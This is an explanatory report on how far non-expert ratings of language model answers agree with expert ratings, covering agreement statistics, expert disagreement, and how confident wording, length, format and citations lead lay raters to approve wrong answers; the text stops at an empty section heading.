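# When non-experts' judgements of language model answers agree with those of experts

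## Lay raters, expert raters and how their agreement is measured

The companies and researchers who build large language models need to know how good the models' answers are. No automatic test exists for most answers, such as a letter of complaint or advice about a sore knee, so they ask people to rate them. Some of these raters know the subject, but many do not, because experts are scarce and expensive, while almost anyone can read a paragraph and say whether it seems good.

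Developers use the ratings to rank models and to train them. If raters approve answers that contain errors, a model can rise in a ranking, or change in training, because of text that an expert would reject. It is therefore important to know when the judgement of people without training in a subject can substitute for that of experts.

A lay rater judges an answer without training in its subject, while an expert rater has training or professional experience in it. Whether someone is a lay or expert rater depends on the question. A cardiologist is an expert rater of an answer about heart failure but a lay rater of an answer about tenancy law. Crowdworkers are lay raters whom researchers hire for small tasks through online marketplaces such as Prolific.

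Much of these ratings' importance comes from their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides this training method into four steps. People first rank several outputs of a model by some criterion, such as harmfulness. If several people ranked the same outputs, the developers combine the rankings, for instance by majority. They then use the results to train a reward model, a second model that scores any possible output. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce more of the outputs that the reward model scores highly. The raters see only a small sample of answers, but the reward model extends their habits, including any habit of approving mistakes, to all the others. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train on the same human comparisons without a separate reward model.

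### What raters do

A rater usually has one of three tasks. They may judge a single answer, for example as correct or incorrect, or score it on a scale, say from 1 to 10. In a pairwise comparison, they see two answers to the same question and pick the better one, sometimes with the option of calling a tie.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) discusses pairwise comparisons and single scores for AI models that act as raters, and much of the discussion applies to people too. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so 6 models make 15 pairs and 20 models make 190. Single scores avoid this growth, but they can miss small differences between two answers, and they drift more than comparisons do. Pairwise comparison also forces the rater to choose even when both answers are wrong, and the choice doesn't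 show whether either answer is right.

To judge the quality of a rating, a researcher needs a reference standard, which can be an answer key, a set of tests that a program must pass, or the judgement of experts. Raters may also see such a reference while rating. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, with each pair shown in both orders. GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials under the ordinary instructions and in 3 of 20 when it was also given a worked solution.

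### Who counts as an expert

Studies use the word "expert" for very different people. MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions that Zheng and colleagues wrote to test chat models, has votes from 58 "expert-level" raters. Most were graduate students, classed as experts on the grounds that they were more skilled than the average crowdworker. The questions range from role-play and travel writing to mathematics, programming and economics, and each rater judged at least 20 drawn at random, so a history student may well have judged a question about code. On many items, the MT-Bench experts were probably lay raters in the sense defined above, though educated and careful ones.

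Other studies used different criteria for expertise. *RAVEL* (2026), a test of how models write, hired 36 "experts in writing" with at least a bachelor's degree, seven of them from engineering subjects. *LMR-BENCH* (2025), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce published research on language models, had much stricter criteria. Its 30 specialists each met at least two of three conditions: a doctorate or several peer-reviewed publications, two first-authored papers at leading venues within five years, and experience as a reviewer or comparable standing.

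Ratings can vary even among licensed professionals. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, compares two groups of physicians who checked the same model answers against lists of criteria. The first group had 90 members, 80 of them residents (doctors still in specialist training). The second had 45, nearly all of them attending physicians, who have completed that training. On a measure that weights "criterion met" and "criterion not met" equally, the same AI grader scored 0.78 against the first group and 0.74 against the second, a modest gap that comes entirely from the choice of doctors.

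How well an AI grader agrees with humans can also depend on whether those humans are experts, so a claim of agreement is hard to interpret without knowing who the raters were. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) had 11 language models rate the items in 20 datasets of human ratings. On graded scales, every model's scores correlated better with those of non-experts than with those of experts. The researchers suggest that non-experts may rely on surface features that language models also pick up on, though they call this explanation speculative.

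### When a disagreement is an error

If a lay rater and an expert disagree about an answer, whether that means the lay rater is wrong depends on what the rating is for. Coyne distinguishes three roles that human ratings can play in training a model.

In the role Coyne calls extension, raters apply the designers' preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge. The only test of a rater's judgement is whether the designers would have made the same one. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, a model OpenAI described in 2022. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended not to choose raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

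In the evidence role, raters report on something that doesn't depend on the designers. This can be a fact, such as whether a statement is true, or a community's beliefs or preferences, such as whether it finds a phrase offensive. Coyne places Anthropic's early work on RLHF in this category. Anthropic let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by how much they agreed.

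The last role is authority, where the raters' verdicts count because of who the raters are. A random and representative sample of the population acts as a kind of small legislature, whose decision binds the developer to some extent even if nobody can show that it is correct.

A gap between lay and expert ratings means something different in each role. When ratings are evidence about a fact, a lay rater who contradicts a competent expert is probably mistaken. Under extension, the lay rater is mistaken only if the designers agree with the expert. When ratings are evidence about public taste, the expert's opinion is one among many and perhaps untypical. Under authority, no rating can be wrong, and Coyne regards measures of agreement between raters as inappropriate.

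Coyne would choose the raters' role by the kind of question. The tone of a model's replies falls mainly under extension, offensiveness falls mainly under evidence about the community, and whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US presidential election falls mainly under authority. Whether a medication dose is correct calls for evidence about facts because, Coyne argues, designers know no more than the raters. That is true, but crowdworkers know no more than the designers either, and Coyne's own rule for the evidence role is to choose raters by their knowledge of the domain. There would need to be some other reason to trust a lay rating of a dose.

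One rating often has to serve several of these purposes at once. InstructGPT's raters had instructions to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that such wording leaves raters unsure whose standard to apply. A rater who picks the friendlier of two medical answers may be right about the tone but wrong about the dose, and a single choice can't record those judgements separately. Coyne therefore recommends splitting the task into separate dimensions.

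### Percent agreement and kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, warns that it can overstate reliability, especially when one verdict is much more common than the other. In an invented example, experts call 80 of 100 answers correct, and a lay rater approves 76 of those 80 but also 14 of the 20 wrong ones. Their percent agreement is 82%, even though the lay rater rejects only 6 of the 20 wrong answers.

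| | Lay rater approves | Lay rater rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts call it correct | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Experts call it wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The lay rater and the experts agree on 76 + 6 = 82 answers, so percent agreement is 82%. That is only two percentage points more than a person would score by approving every answer without reading it.

Kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

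kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each kept the same overall approval rate but chose which answers to approve at random. Experts approve 80% of the answers and the lay rater 90%, so by chance both would approve 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% and both would reject 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, for a total of 74%. Kappa is then (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.31. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and negative values mean agreement worse than chance. A common scale, which Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, would label 0.31 "fair", though James notes that not all researchers accept such thresholds.

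Neither figure directly shows the false approval rate, which is the share of wrong answers that the rater accepts as correct. This rate matters most to a person who relies on the rater to catch mistakes, and here it is 14 out of 20, or 70%. The approval rate, which is the share of all answers that the rater accepts, is 90%.

The three measures also react differently when the mix of answers changes. Suppose that the same lay rater, who approves 95% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones, judges a weaker and a stronger model as well:

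| Share of answers that are correct | Percent agreement | Kappa | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.5% | 0.25 | 70% |
| 80% | 82% | 0.31 | 70% |
| 95% | 92% | 0.22 | 70% |

As models improve, such a rater appears to agree with experts more often without having learned anything. Kappa is less affected than percent agreement, but it also shifts, so two studies with different shares of correct answers are hard to compare using either measure. The false approval rate does not change as long as the wrong answers remain equally hard to spot.

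Gaps of this size occur in real data. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports how 21 AI models performed as raters on three benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where the rater picks one of two answers or calls a tie, percent agreement exceeded kappa by 39 percentage points on average, and a rater with 85% agreement had a kappa of only about 0.48. On RewardBench, where the rater picks one of two answers, the average gap was 10 points, so 85% agreement can reflect quite different degrees of skill on the two benchmarks.

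When nearly all items get the same verdict, chance agreement is so high that kappa can be near zero even when the raters seldom differ. In *AdversaBench* (2026), which uses prompts meant to make models fail, two AI judges gave the same verdict on 87% of cases but had a kappa of −0.05. One judge passed 3% of the cases and the other passed 10%, with no overlap. The low kappa is fair in a sense, because the judges did not agree on which answers deserved to pass, but it is based on a handful of cases. James describes an alternative, Gwet's AC1, that is more stable when one verdict dominates. Researchers can also publish the full two-by-two table, which lets readers calculate all these measures.

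### Several raters and graded scores

Kappa in its basic form needs two raters who judge the same items. Crowdworkers seldom fit that pattern: each sees a few answers, and different people see different ones. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of raters and tolerates gaps. It starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The researcher decides how much each kind of disagreement counts. For yes-or-no verdicts, every mismatch counts as one, while on a scale, a difference of four points can count more than a difference of one. Alpha and kappa are nearly equal when two raters give yes-or-no verdicts and no ratings are missing. In the worked example, alpha is 0.30.

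*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether AI assistants respect their users' ability to decide for themselves. In the study, 468 Prolific workers judged 900 responses, with about five workers per response. Alpha was 0.32 between a single worker and the average of the others, and 0.58 between OpenAI's model o3 and the average of the workers. The researchers state that crowdworkers are not a source of ground truth. When the researchers looked by hand at cases where the model and the workers differed, they tended to side with the model.

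Many studies use the intraclass correlation for scores on a scale. It gives the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or random noise. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, explain why it is useful to calculate more than one version. The consistency version ignores a constant offset between raters, while the absolute-agreement version is lowered by it. Suppose an expert scores five answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a lay rater scores the same answers 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The consistency version is 1, because both raters put the answers in the same order at the same distances, but the absolute-agreement version is only 0.56. A gap between the two versions is a sign of systematic bias, in this case the lay rater's generosity. That generosity does no harm when choosing the best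 of the five answers, but it does when deciding which are good enough to show to a patient.

Lay raters can agree very little even with one another. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, asked 94 adults in the United States to rate replies that a language model had written to people in distress. The intraclass correlation for a single lay rater was 0.29 for how much a reply soothed the person and 0.08 for how much it endorsed the person's own view of events. A value of 0.08 means that differences between the replies accounted for only about 8% of the variation in scores.

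### The expert ceiling

Experts also disagree with each other, so it would be unreasonable to expect a lay rater to agree with experts more often than experts agree among themselves. The rate of agreement among experts is the expert ceiling, and a lay–expert agreement rate is meaningful only when compared with it.

The ceiling on agreement is often lower than outsiders would guess. Zheng and colleagues define agreement on MT-Bench as the probability that two randomly chosen raters give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. For the first part of each question, two human raters agreed 81% of the time excluding ties, compared with 50% for random votes. Including ties, they agreed 63% of the time, compared with 33% for random votes. A lay–expert agreement of 65% would therefore be about at the ceiling if ties are included, but well below it if they are excluded.

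*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed some 61,000 judgements by 186 physicians on whether a model's answer to a health question met a given criterion. In 22.5% of cases, the physicians who judged the same item did not all agree. Because they found the criterion met 77% of the time, two of them would agree by chance in about 65% of cases. Their agreement of roughly 78% therefore gives a chance-corrected value of about 0.37, not much above the 0.31 of the imaginary lay rater.

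Physicians differed little in how strict they were. The identity of the physician accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts and the criterion for 16%, while the rest depended on the particular case. Physicians agreed on answers that were clearly good or clearly bad and split over those in between. This pattern is partly a product of the method, since Borgohain and Mariathas measured the quality of an answer by the same physicians' votes, but a weaker form of it remained when they excluded the vote being analysed. Missing context and ambiguous phrasing in a question more than doubled the odds of a split, whereas real medical uncertainty made no difference. The ceiling set by expert agreement therefore depends on the items as much as on the experts. A researcher who fills a test with borderline or badly specified questions will find a low ceiling, and lay raters will compare well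 with it.

Chi and colleagues had two clinically trained raters score 60 of the replies to people in distress. They report agreement as weighted kappa, which counts close ratings as partial agreement, so their figures are not directly comparable with unweighted kappa.

| | Soothing | Offering another view | Endorsing the writer's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert with the other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
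| Lay average with expert average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The first two rows of the last column are not directly comparable, although the lay raters seem to match the level of agreement between experts. The first row compares one expert with another, while the second compares averages, in which individual quirks partly cancel out. Chi and colleagues give this warning about the AI raters in their study, whose agreement with the expert average also exceeded the agreement between the two experts, and it applies equally to lay raters. The expert figure of 0.40 is also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. A fair test would compare single lay raters with single experts, or pools of equal size.

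The word "ceiling" can also mislead. James cites an argument by Richie and colleagues (2022) that agreement between human raters does not set a hard limit on how well a machine can do. It does not set one for people either. When an answer key or a program test exists, a researcher can score lay raters and experts against it separately, and a careful lay rater can score higher than a hurried expert. Disagreement among experts limits what anyone can show about a lay rater only when expert judgement is itself the reference standard. Even full agreement does not prove that a judgement is correct, since two people can make the same mistake.

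### Single answers and rankings

All the measures so far concern item-level agreement, which is how often two raters give the same verdict on the same answer or pair. Ranking agreement is how similarly two groups of raters order a set of models, and neither kind of agreement guarantees the other. A developer who wants to know which of several models is best needs ranking agreement.

In pairwise comparisons, a lay rater who agrees with experts on more pairs can still be worse at ranking the models. For example, suppose experts prefer model A to model B in 60% of pairs, and a lay rater agrees with them 65% of the time, whichever model they prefer. This rater votes for A in 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 53% of pairs, so over about a thousand such votes A should come out ahead, matching the experts' ranking. A second lay rater likes the style of model B, and agrees with the experts in 90% of the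 pairs where they prefer B but only 65% of those where they prefer A. This rater agrees with the experts in 75% of pairs overall, but votes for B in 57% of pairs and so ranks the wrong model first.

In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) found that automatic raters can disagree with people about individual answers and still rank models in nearly the same order. They took nine language models' answers to 400 trivia questions and had other models mark them right or wrong. Human markers agreed with each other almost perfectly. A small model, Mistral 7B, and a crude program that looked for the reference answer inside the response reached chance-corrected agreement with the human markers of only 0.66 and 0.64. Their rankings of the nine models nevertheless had correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 with the human ranking, where 1 means an identical order. This was because each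 rater's errors were much the same for every model. But even automatic raters with more than 90% agreement sometimes gave a model a score more than 10 points away from the human one.

A formula shows when this works. Let c be the share of a model's answers that are correct, s the share of correct answers that the rater approves, and f the false approval rate. Then

approval rate = c·s + (1 − c)·f

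The first term counts the correct answers that the rater approves, and the second counts the wrong ones. If s and f are the same for every model, and s is larger than f, a model with more correct answers always gets more approval, but the gap in approval is smaller than the gap in accuracy. With s = 0.95 and f = 0.7, a model that is right 50% of the time gets 82.5% approval and one that is right 60% of the time gets 85%, so a difference of 10 points in accuracy becomes a difference of 2.5 points in approval.

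If f differs between models, the less accurate model can get the higher approval rate. Suppose s is still 0.95 for both. One model is right half the time, but its errors are hard to spot, so f = 0.7 and its approval rate is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 82.5%. The other is right 60% of the time, but its errors are more obvious, so f = 0.4 and its approval rate is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 73%. The first model would have had the higher approval rate with any f above 0.51.

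Epidemiologists know this formula from the study of imperfect medical tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls it the classical misclassification relationship. Rogan and Gladen turned it round in 1978 to recover the true share from the observed one:

c = (approval rate − f) / (s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for AI raters, with s and f estimated from a smaller set of answers whose right verdicts are known. The same algebra works for human raters. A developer could pay experts to check a few hundred answers, estimate how often lay raters approve right and wrong ones, and correct the lay ratings of the rest.

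The correction depends on the error rates carrying over from one model to another. If the developer in the example measured f = 0.7 on the first model and applied it to the second, the formula would return (0.73 − 0.7) / (0.95 − 0.7) = 12% correct answers for a model whose true figure is 60%, because the small denominator magnifies the error in f. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, observed the same failure with real answers. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the AI rater Mistral Large had a difference s − f of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 but 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3, which means it accepted Gemma's wrong answers almost as often as its right ones. A comparison that assumed equal error rates ranked the less accurate model first, with little apparent uncertainty. Fiedler advises checking s − f separately for each model before trusting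 any corrected comparison, though this check reduces the expert labour that the correction saves.

Lay raters can misjudge how models compare when one model's errors are easier to accept than another's. A person who cannot check the substance of an answer still sees surface cues such as length, formatting, fluency and a confident tone, and models differ in these as much as they differ in accuracy.

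## How confident and fluent wording affects lay ratings

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed American adults chatbot answers, one of which gave the starting dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug, as 500 mg twice a day. Other participants saw the correct figure, 100 mg. Few people without medical training know the dose, and nothing in the wording reveals the mistake. Both versions have the same structure, level of detail and closing advice to consult a health professional.

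A lay rater in this position still has to give a verdict, so they rely on surface cues. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, describe this using the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory of persuasion. In this model, people look at an argument's content when they are willing and able to assess it, but rely more on peripheral features, such as clear structure and fluent language, when they lack the knowledge or energy to do so. Text that is easy to read also tends to seem truer.

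Non-experts can often judge how well a person knows a subject by how confidently and fluently they write about it. People who know a subject can usually write about it at length and without hesitation, while those who don't tend to be vague. This link is weaker for language models because they can write a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one.

The value of a cue depends on how much more often it appears in right answers than in wrong ones:

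odds that an answer is right, given the cue = odds before seeing the cue × (share of right answers with the cue / share of wrong answers with the cue)

Raters who have learned to treat a confident tone as a sign of accuracy are using real evidence if the source sounds confident more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose that 80% of a source's answers are right, which is odds of 4 to 1, and that it sounds confident in 90% of its right answers and 45% of its wrong ones. A confident tone then doubles the odds that an answer is right to 8 to 1, or about 89%, and a hesitant tone lowers the probability to about 42%.

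Now suppose that a model is also right 80% of the time but sounds sure in 90% of both its right and its wrong answers. An answer then has an 80% chance of being right whatever its tone. A rater who keeps the old habit will put that chance at 89% for confident answers and 42% for hesitant ones, trusting confident answers too much and hesitant ones far too little.

### Assertive and cautious answers

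In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested the effect of tone by changing how models wrote. They had five models, including Llama 2 13B Chat and Falcon 40B, summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They gave each model either no extra instructions or one of four that the raters never saw. These told the model to be cautious and uncertain, to be authoritative and persuasive, to use short and simple words, or to use complex and technical language.

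Separate groups of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of the 1,500 outputs, marked errors in them, and rated how assertive and complex they were. The group that marked errors was told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The three researchers then annotated 300 outputs themselves as an "expert" reference standard. This standard is imperfect because they specialise in language models rather than the subjects of the answers, and they knew the hypothesis.

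The table shows the share of answers in which each group marked a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Without extra instructions, crowdworkers marked about a fifth as many answers as wrong as the researchers did. Even if every answer they marked really was wrong, they missed at least 79% of the wrong answers (the false approval rate). The same calculation gives at least 91% for assertive answers and at least 43% for cautious ones. These minimums are rough because the researchers annotated only some of the answers that the crowdworkers saw.

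Tone therefore changed the false approval rate. When that rate differs between models, approval rates can rank them in the wrong order, as happened here. Crowdworkers found no factual error in 97.8% of assertive answers and 92.9% of cautious ones, so they would rank the assertive version first. The researchers found no factual error in 75.4% of assertive answers and 87.5% of cautious ones, which puts the cautious version first. Hosking and colleagues suggest that the cautious answers contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong.

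The researchers' rates are based on 300 outputs, about 60 for each row of the table. They found errors in about 14 assertive answers and about six cautious ones, too few to be sure that assertive answers contained more errors. The undercounting by crowdworkers is much clearer, since in every row except the cautious one they marked less than a quarter as many answers as the researchers did.

An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests how tone might affect fact-checking. To test whether crowdworkers were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues paired some answers with the wrong question. Crowdworkers rated these answers lower than the alternative more than 97% of the time, so they were clearly reading. But they also marked more factual errors in them, even though they had been told to judge the facts regardless of the question. The researchers suspect that raters first form an impression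 of the whole answer, and that this impression influences how they judge each detail. Assertive wording could work in the same way, because answers that crowdworkers rated as more assertive also got higher quality scores (a correlation of 0.68).

### Answers with planted errors

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2025) controlled which errors the answers contained. They chose 40 general questions that need no specialist knowledge and had GPT-4 write twelve versions of the answer to each. Some versions were correct, and others contained factual errors, spelling mistakes or bad grammar. Each type came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. The researchers checked the answers by hand and edited those that didn't have the intended flaws. Some of the major factual errors were blatant, such as a recommendation to drink ten cups of coffee a day to cope with stress.

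In pairwise comparisons, 377 crowdworkers picked the better answer or called a tie. Twenty "experts" judged 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. They all had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country and had attended two tutorials on the rating criteria.

Wu and Aji turned the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64%, counting a tie as half a win. The next table shows how many points each flaw lowered the rating, compared with a correct answer of about 100 words.

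| Flaw | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| One minor factual error | 17 | 25 |
| Several minor factual errors | 59 | 138 |
| Several major factual errors | 66 | 270 |
| Spelling mistakes | 50 | 24 |
| Bad grammar | 76 | 54 |
| Half the length, no errors | 121 | 133 |

Several major factual errors lowered crowdworkers' ratings slightly less than bad grammar did, and about half as much as being short did. The experts marked down short answers to a similar degree, but they penalised several major factual errors about four times as heavily as the crowdworkers did. These ratings imply that a long answer with major errors would score 58% against a short correct one among crowdworkers and 31% among experts.

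Some of this preference for length may be legitimate, because a longer answer can be more useful even if parts of it are wrong. Wu and Aji therefore had raters compare the answers again, judging accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. On accuracy alone, crowdworkers still rated long answers with major errors (1030 points) above short correct ones (963). Experts rated the short correct answers higher, at 1040 points to 963.

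The experts' advantage can't have come mainly from knowledge of the subjects, since Wu and Aji chose questions that the general public could understand and answer. By this report's definition, these experts were lay raters with better preparation. They also took about two minutes per comparison, while the crowdworkers were only required to spend at least 20 seconds. The experiment suggests that instruction and care can make a large difference when raters know enough to spot the errors. It doesn't show how much they would help when spotting an error takes specialist knowledge, as with a wrong drug dose.

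Experts and non-experts had very low agreement on individual comparisons, with a kappa of 0.08. Only one expert judged each of the 200 comparisons, so this figure can't be compared with how well experts agree with each other.

### The same text in a different format

The format of a text can also affect how credible it seems. *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments on this with 1,222 people. Participants read or heard short texts on general topics such as appendicitis and the Titanic. Some saw each text as an encyclopedia page, others watched a chatbot type it out, and a third group heard it from a voice assistant. The words were the same in all three formats.

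Half of the texts contained errors, some of which readers could find by logic alone. For example, one text advised people who meet a wolf to make loud noises to avoid being noticed. Participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each text was. Anderl and colleagues then compared the ratings of accurate and inaccurate texts. A larger gap means that people are better at telling them apart.

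The gap was smaller for the voice assistant than for the encyclopedia page in both experiments, but for the text-based chatbot this difference from the encyclopedia was significant only in the second (p = 0.029, compared with p = 0.21 in the first). The paper's conclusion that a conversational style makes errors harder to notice is therefore better supported for speech than for typed text. A simpler disadvantage of speech is that listeners can't go back over a sentence.

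Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero found a clearer effect for chatbots. They showed 405 people in Poland four health texts, two true and two false, presented as an online article, a conversation with ChatGPT or a post in a discussion forum. The false texts promoted urine therapy and claimed that most people with high blood pressure need no medication. Participants rated the texts' credibility from 1 to 5.

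| Format | True texts | False texts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

The format made no significant difference to the ratings of true texts, but participants found false texts more credible in the chatbot conversation than in the article, and most credible in the forum. The effect was no smaller among people who often used language models. Since the forum had the largest effect, the cause can't be something unique to AI. The formats also differed in ways other than conversational style, since the article had a photograph and the forum post came from a user whose name suggested expertise in health. There were only two false texts, so the result may also depend on their particular claims.

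### Length, stated certainty and citations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied the length of an explanation separately from the certainty it expressed. The 301 participants, most without specialist knowledge of the topics, saw exam or trivia questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

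The researchers measured how well these estimates separated right from wrong answers with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities for their answers scored 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about the answers' reliability that the models' wording did not convey.

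In a second experiment, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the median lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. The shortest version gave only the answer and the statement of certainty. Participants gave higher estimates when the model sounded more certain and when the explanation was longer. But the long explanations did not help them find errors, with an AUC of 0.54 for the long version and 0.57 for the shortest.

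Warren and colleagues examined confidence signals that a chatbot's interface might add to an answer. Each of their 5,151 participants saw one screenshot of a conversation about plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of labetalol. The answer was right or wrong, and most participants also saw a signal of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a phrase like "plant experts agree". The researchers assigned these signals independently of whether the answer was right.

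Participants who were shown how confident the model was said to be rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.77 on average and wrong answers at 3.62, on a scale from 1 to 5. Answers with high stated confidence also averaged 3.77, and those with low stated confidence 3.62, so an arbitrary label affected the ratings as much as correctness did. Both effects were small, which is worrying mainly because wrong answers still scored well above the middle of the scale. One of them gave the acceleration of a 2 kg block under a force of 4 newtons as 8 metres per second squared, the result of multiplying the two numbers instead of dividing.

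Part of the problem with stated confidence is that people don't agree on what it means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users. Some took a percentage to be the probability that the answer was correct, and others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again.

Citations should be more useful than a confident tone, because a reader can follow them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links from a web search for the answer's text, while others got random links from earlier participants' questions.

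Ding and colleagues report that people trusted answers with citations more, and that five citations had no more effect than one. Even random citations raised trust, though less than relevant ones did. Participants checked the citations of only 193 out of 1,976 answers, about 10%, even though hovering over a link to see its address counted as a check. When people did check random citations, they trusted the answer no more than an answer without citations. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, by contrast, about 95% of 1,000 AI users said they verified chatbot answers at least some of the time.

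Ding and colleagues measured trust but did not record whether the answers were correct, so their experiment gives no false approval rate. Even the relevant links were not the answer's sources, because the search took place after ChatGPT had written the answer. The effect of citations also depends on the type of question. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) had people choose the more trustworthy of two answers, then choose again after seeing an explanation, such as a list of sources. Sources raised trust the most of the explanations tested, but only for factual or technical questions. People largely ignored them for subjective questions.

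In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini about a summit on AI and democracy that never took place. Gemini described the event and its outcomes, and cited credible documents on the same themes. The researchers also noticed that their evaluators relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. There were only three evaluators, all academics, so this is a preliminary observation that needs follow-up.

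### Bias or sensible inference

It can be reasonable to use surface cues. The best evidence for this is a further analysis by Steyvers and colleagues of their second experiment. They kept only the ratings where the certainty of the wording matched the model's internal probability, so that "I am not sure" appeared when that probability was low. In these ratings, participants' estimates were closer to the truth and separated right from wrong answers better than with the ordinary explanations. Participants had responded to the wording in the same way throughout, and their response became useful once the wording was informative.

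An experiment in which a change of tone changes the ratings does not prove that raters are biased. Warren and colleagues used arbitrary confidence labels, but the participants could not know this. Such labels would be informative in a well-made product, so it was sensible for participants to give them some weight.

Other results are harder to defend as inference. Participants in a study by Anderl and colleagues found the same text more credible when a voice assistant or, in the second experiment, a chatbot presented it than when it appeared on an online encyclopedia page. Yet they rated online encyclopedias as more trustworthy in general than chatbots and voice assistants. If they had inferred the text's quality from its source's reputation, they would have believed the encyclopedia page most.

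A sensible rater would also rely less on cues such as tone when better evidence is available. Doubting that ten cups of coffee relieve stress takes no training, yet Wu and Aji's crowdworkers gave such errors little weight even when judging accuracy alone. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers could look things up and still missed most of the errors that the researchers found. They may have been saving effort rather than acting on a mistaken belief about tone. They earned £0.60 for checking two answers for seven kinds of error, and checking every fact thoroughly would have taken much longer than the pay justified.

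To separate bias from inference properly, researchers would need to know how well a confident tone predicts correctness among the answers being rated, and compare this with the weight raters give it. They could also test whether raters learn from feedback. One group would rate answers whose tone matched their accuracy, another would rate answers whose tone was random, and both would find out after each rating whether the answer was right. Raters in the second group who make sensible inferences should stop relying on tone, so it would be a bias if they continued to prefer confident answers.

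Raters may favour confident answers because they are biased, or because they reasonably treat confidence as a sign of accuracy. The difference matters for deciding how to help raters, but much less for deciding whether to rely on their ratings. Once confident wording stops indicating accuracy, a rater who reasons well from it will approve as many wrong answers as a biased one. The link between tone and accuracy can also differ between models, and it can change when developers train a model on ratings that reward assertive wording.

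## Crowd votes and expert votes on general questions

Wu and Aji paid crowdworkers to compare answers to questions the researchers had chosen. A much larger set of lay ratings comes from a public website, now called Arena, where volunteers judge answers to their own questions. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the site, which opened in April 2023.

On Arena, a visitor types any prompt, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation with both before voting for one of them, "tie" or "both are bad". The site shows the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes, and by February 2026 Arena counted more than five million votes.

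Some of these voters are experts on what they ask, but a programmer who asks about code from work may then ask about a skin rash. The site required no registration in its early years, so it had no record of which votes came from people who knew the subject. Chiang and colleagues expected most visitors to be hobbyists and researchers interested in language models, who would not necessarily know about other subjects, such as medicine.

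### From votes to a ranking

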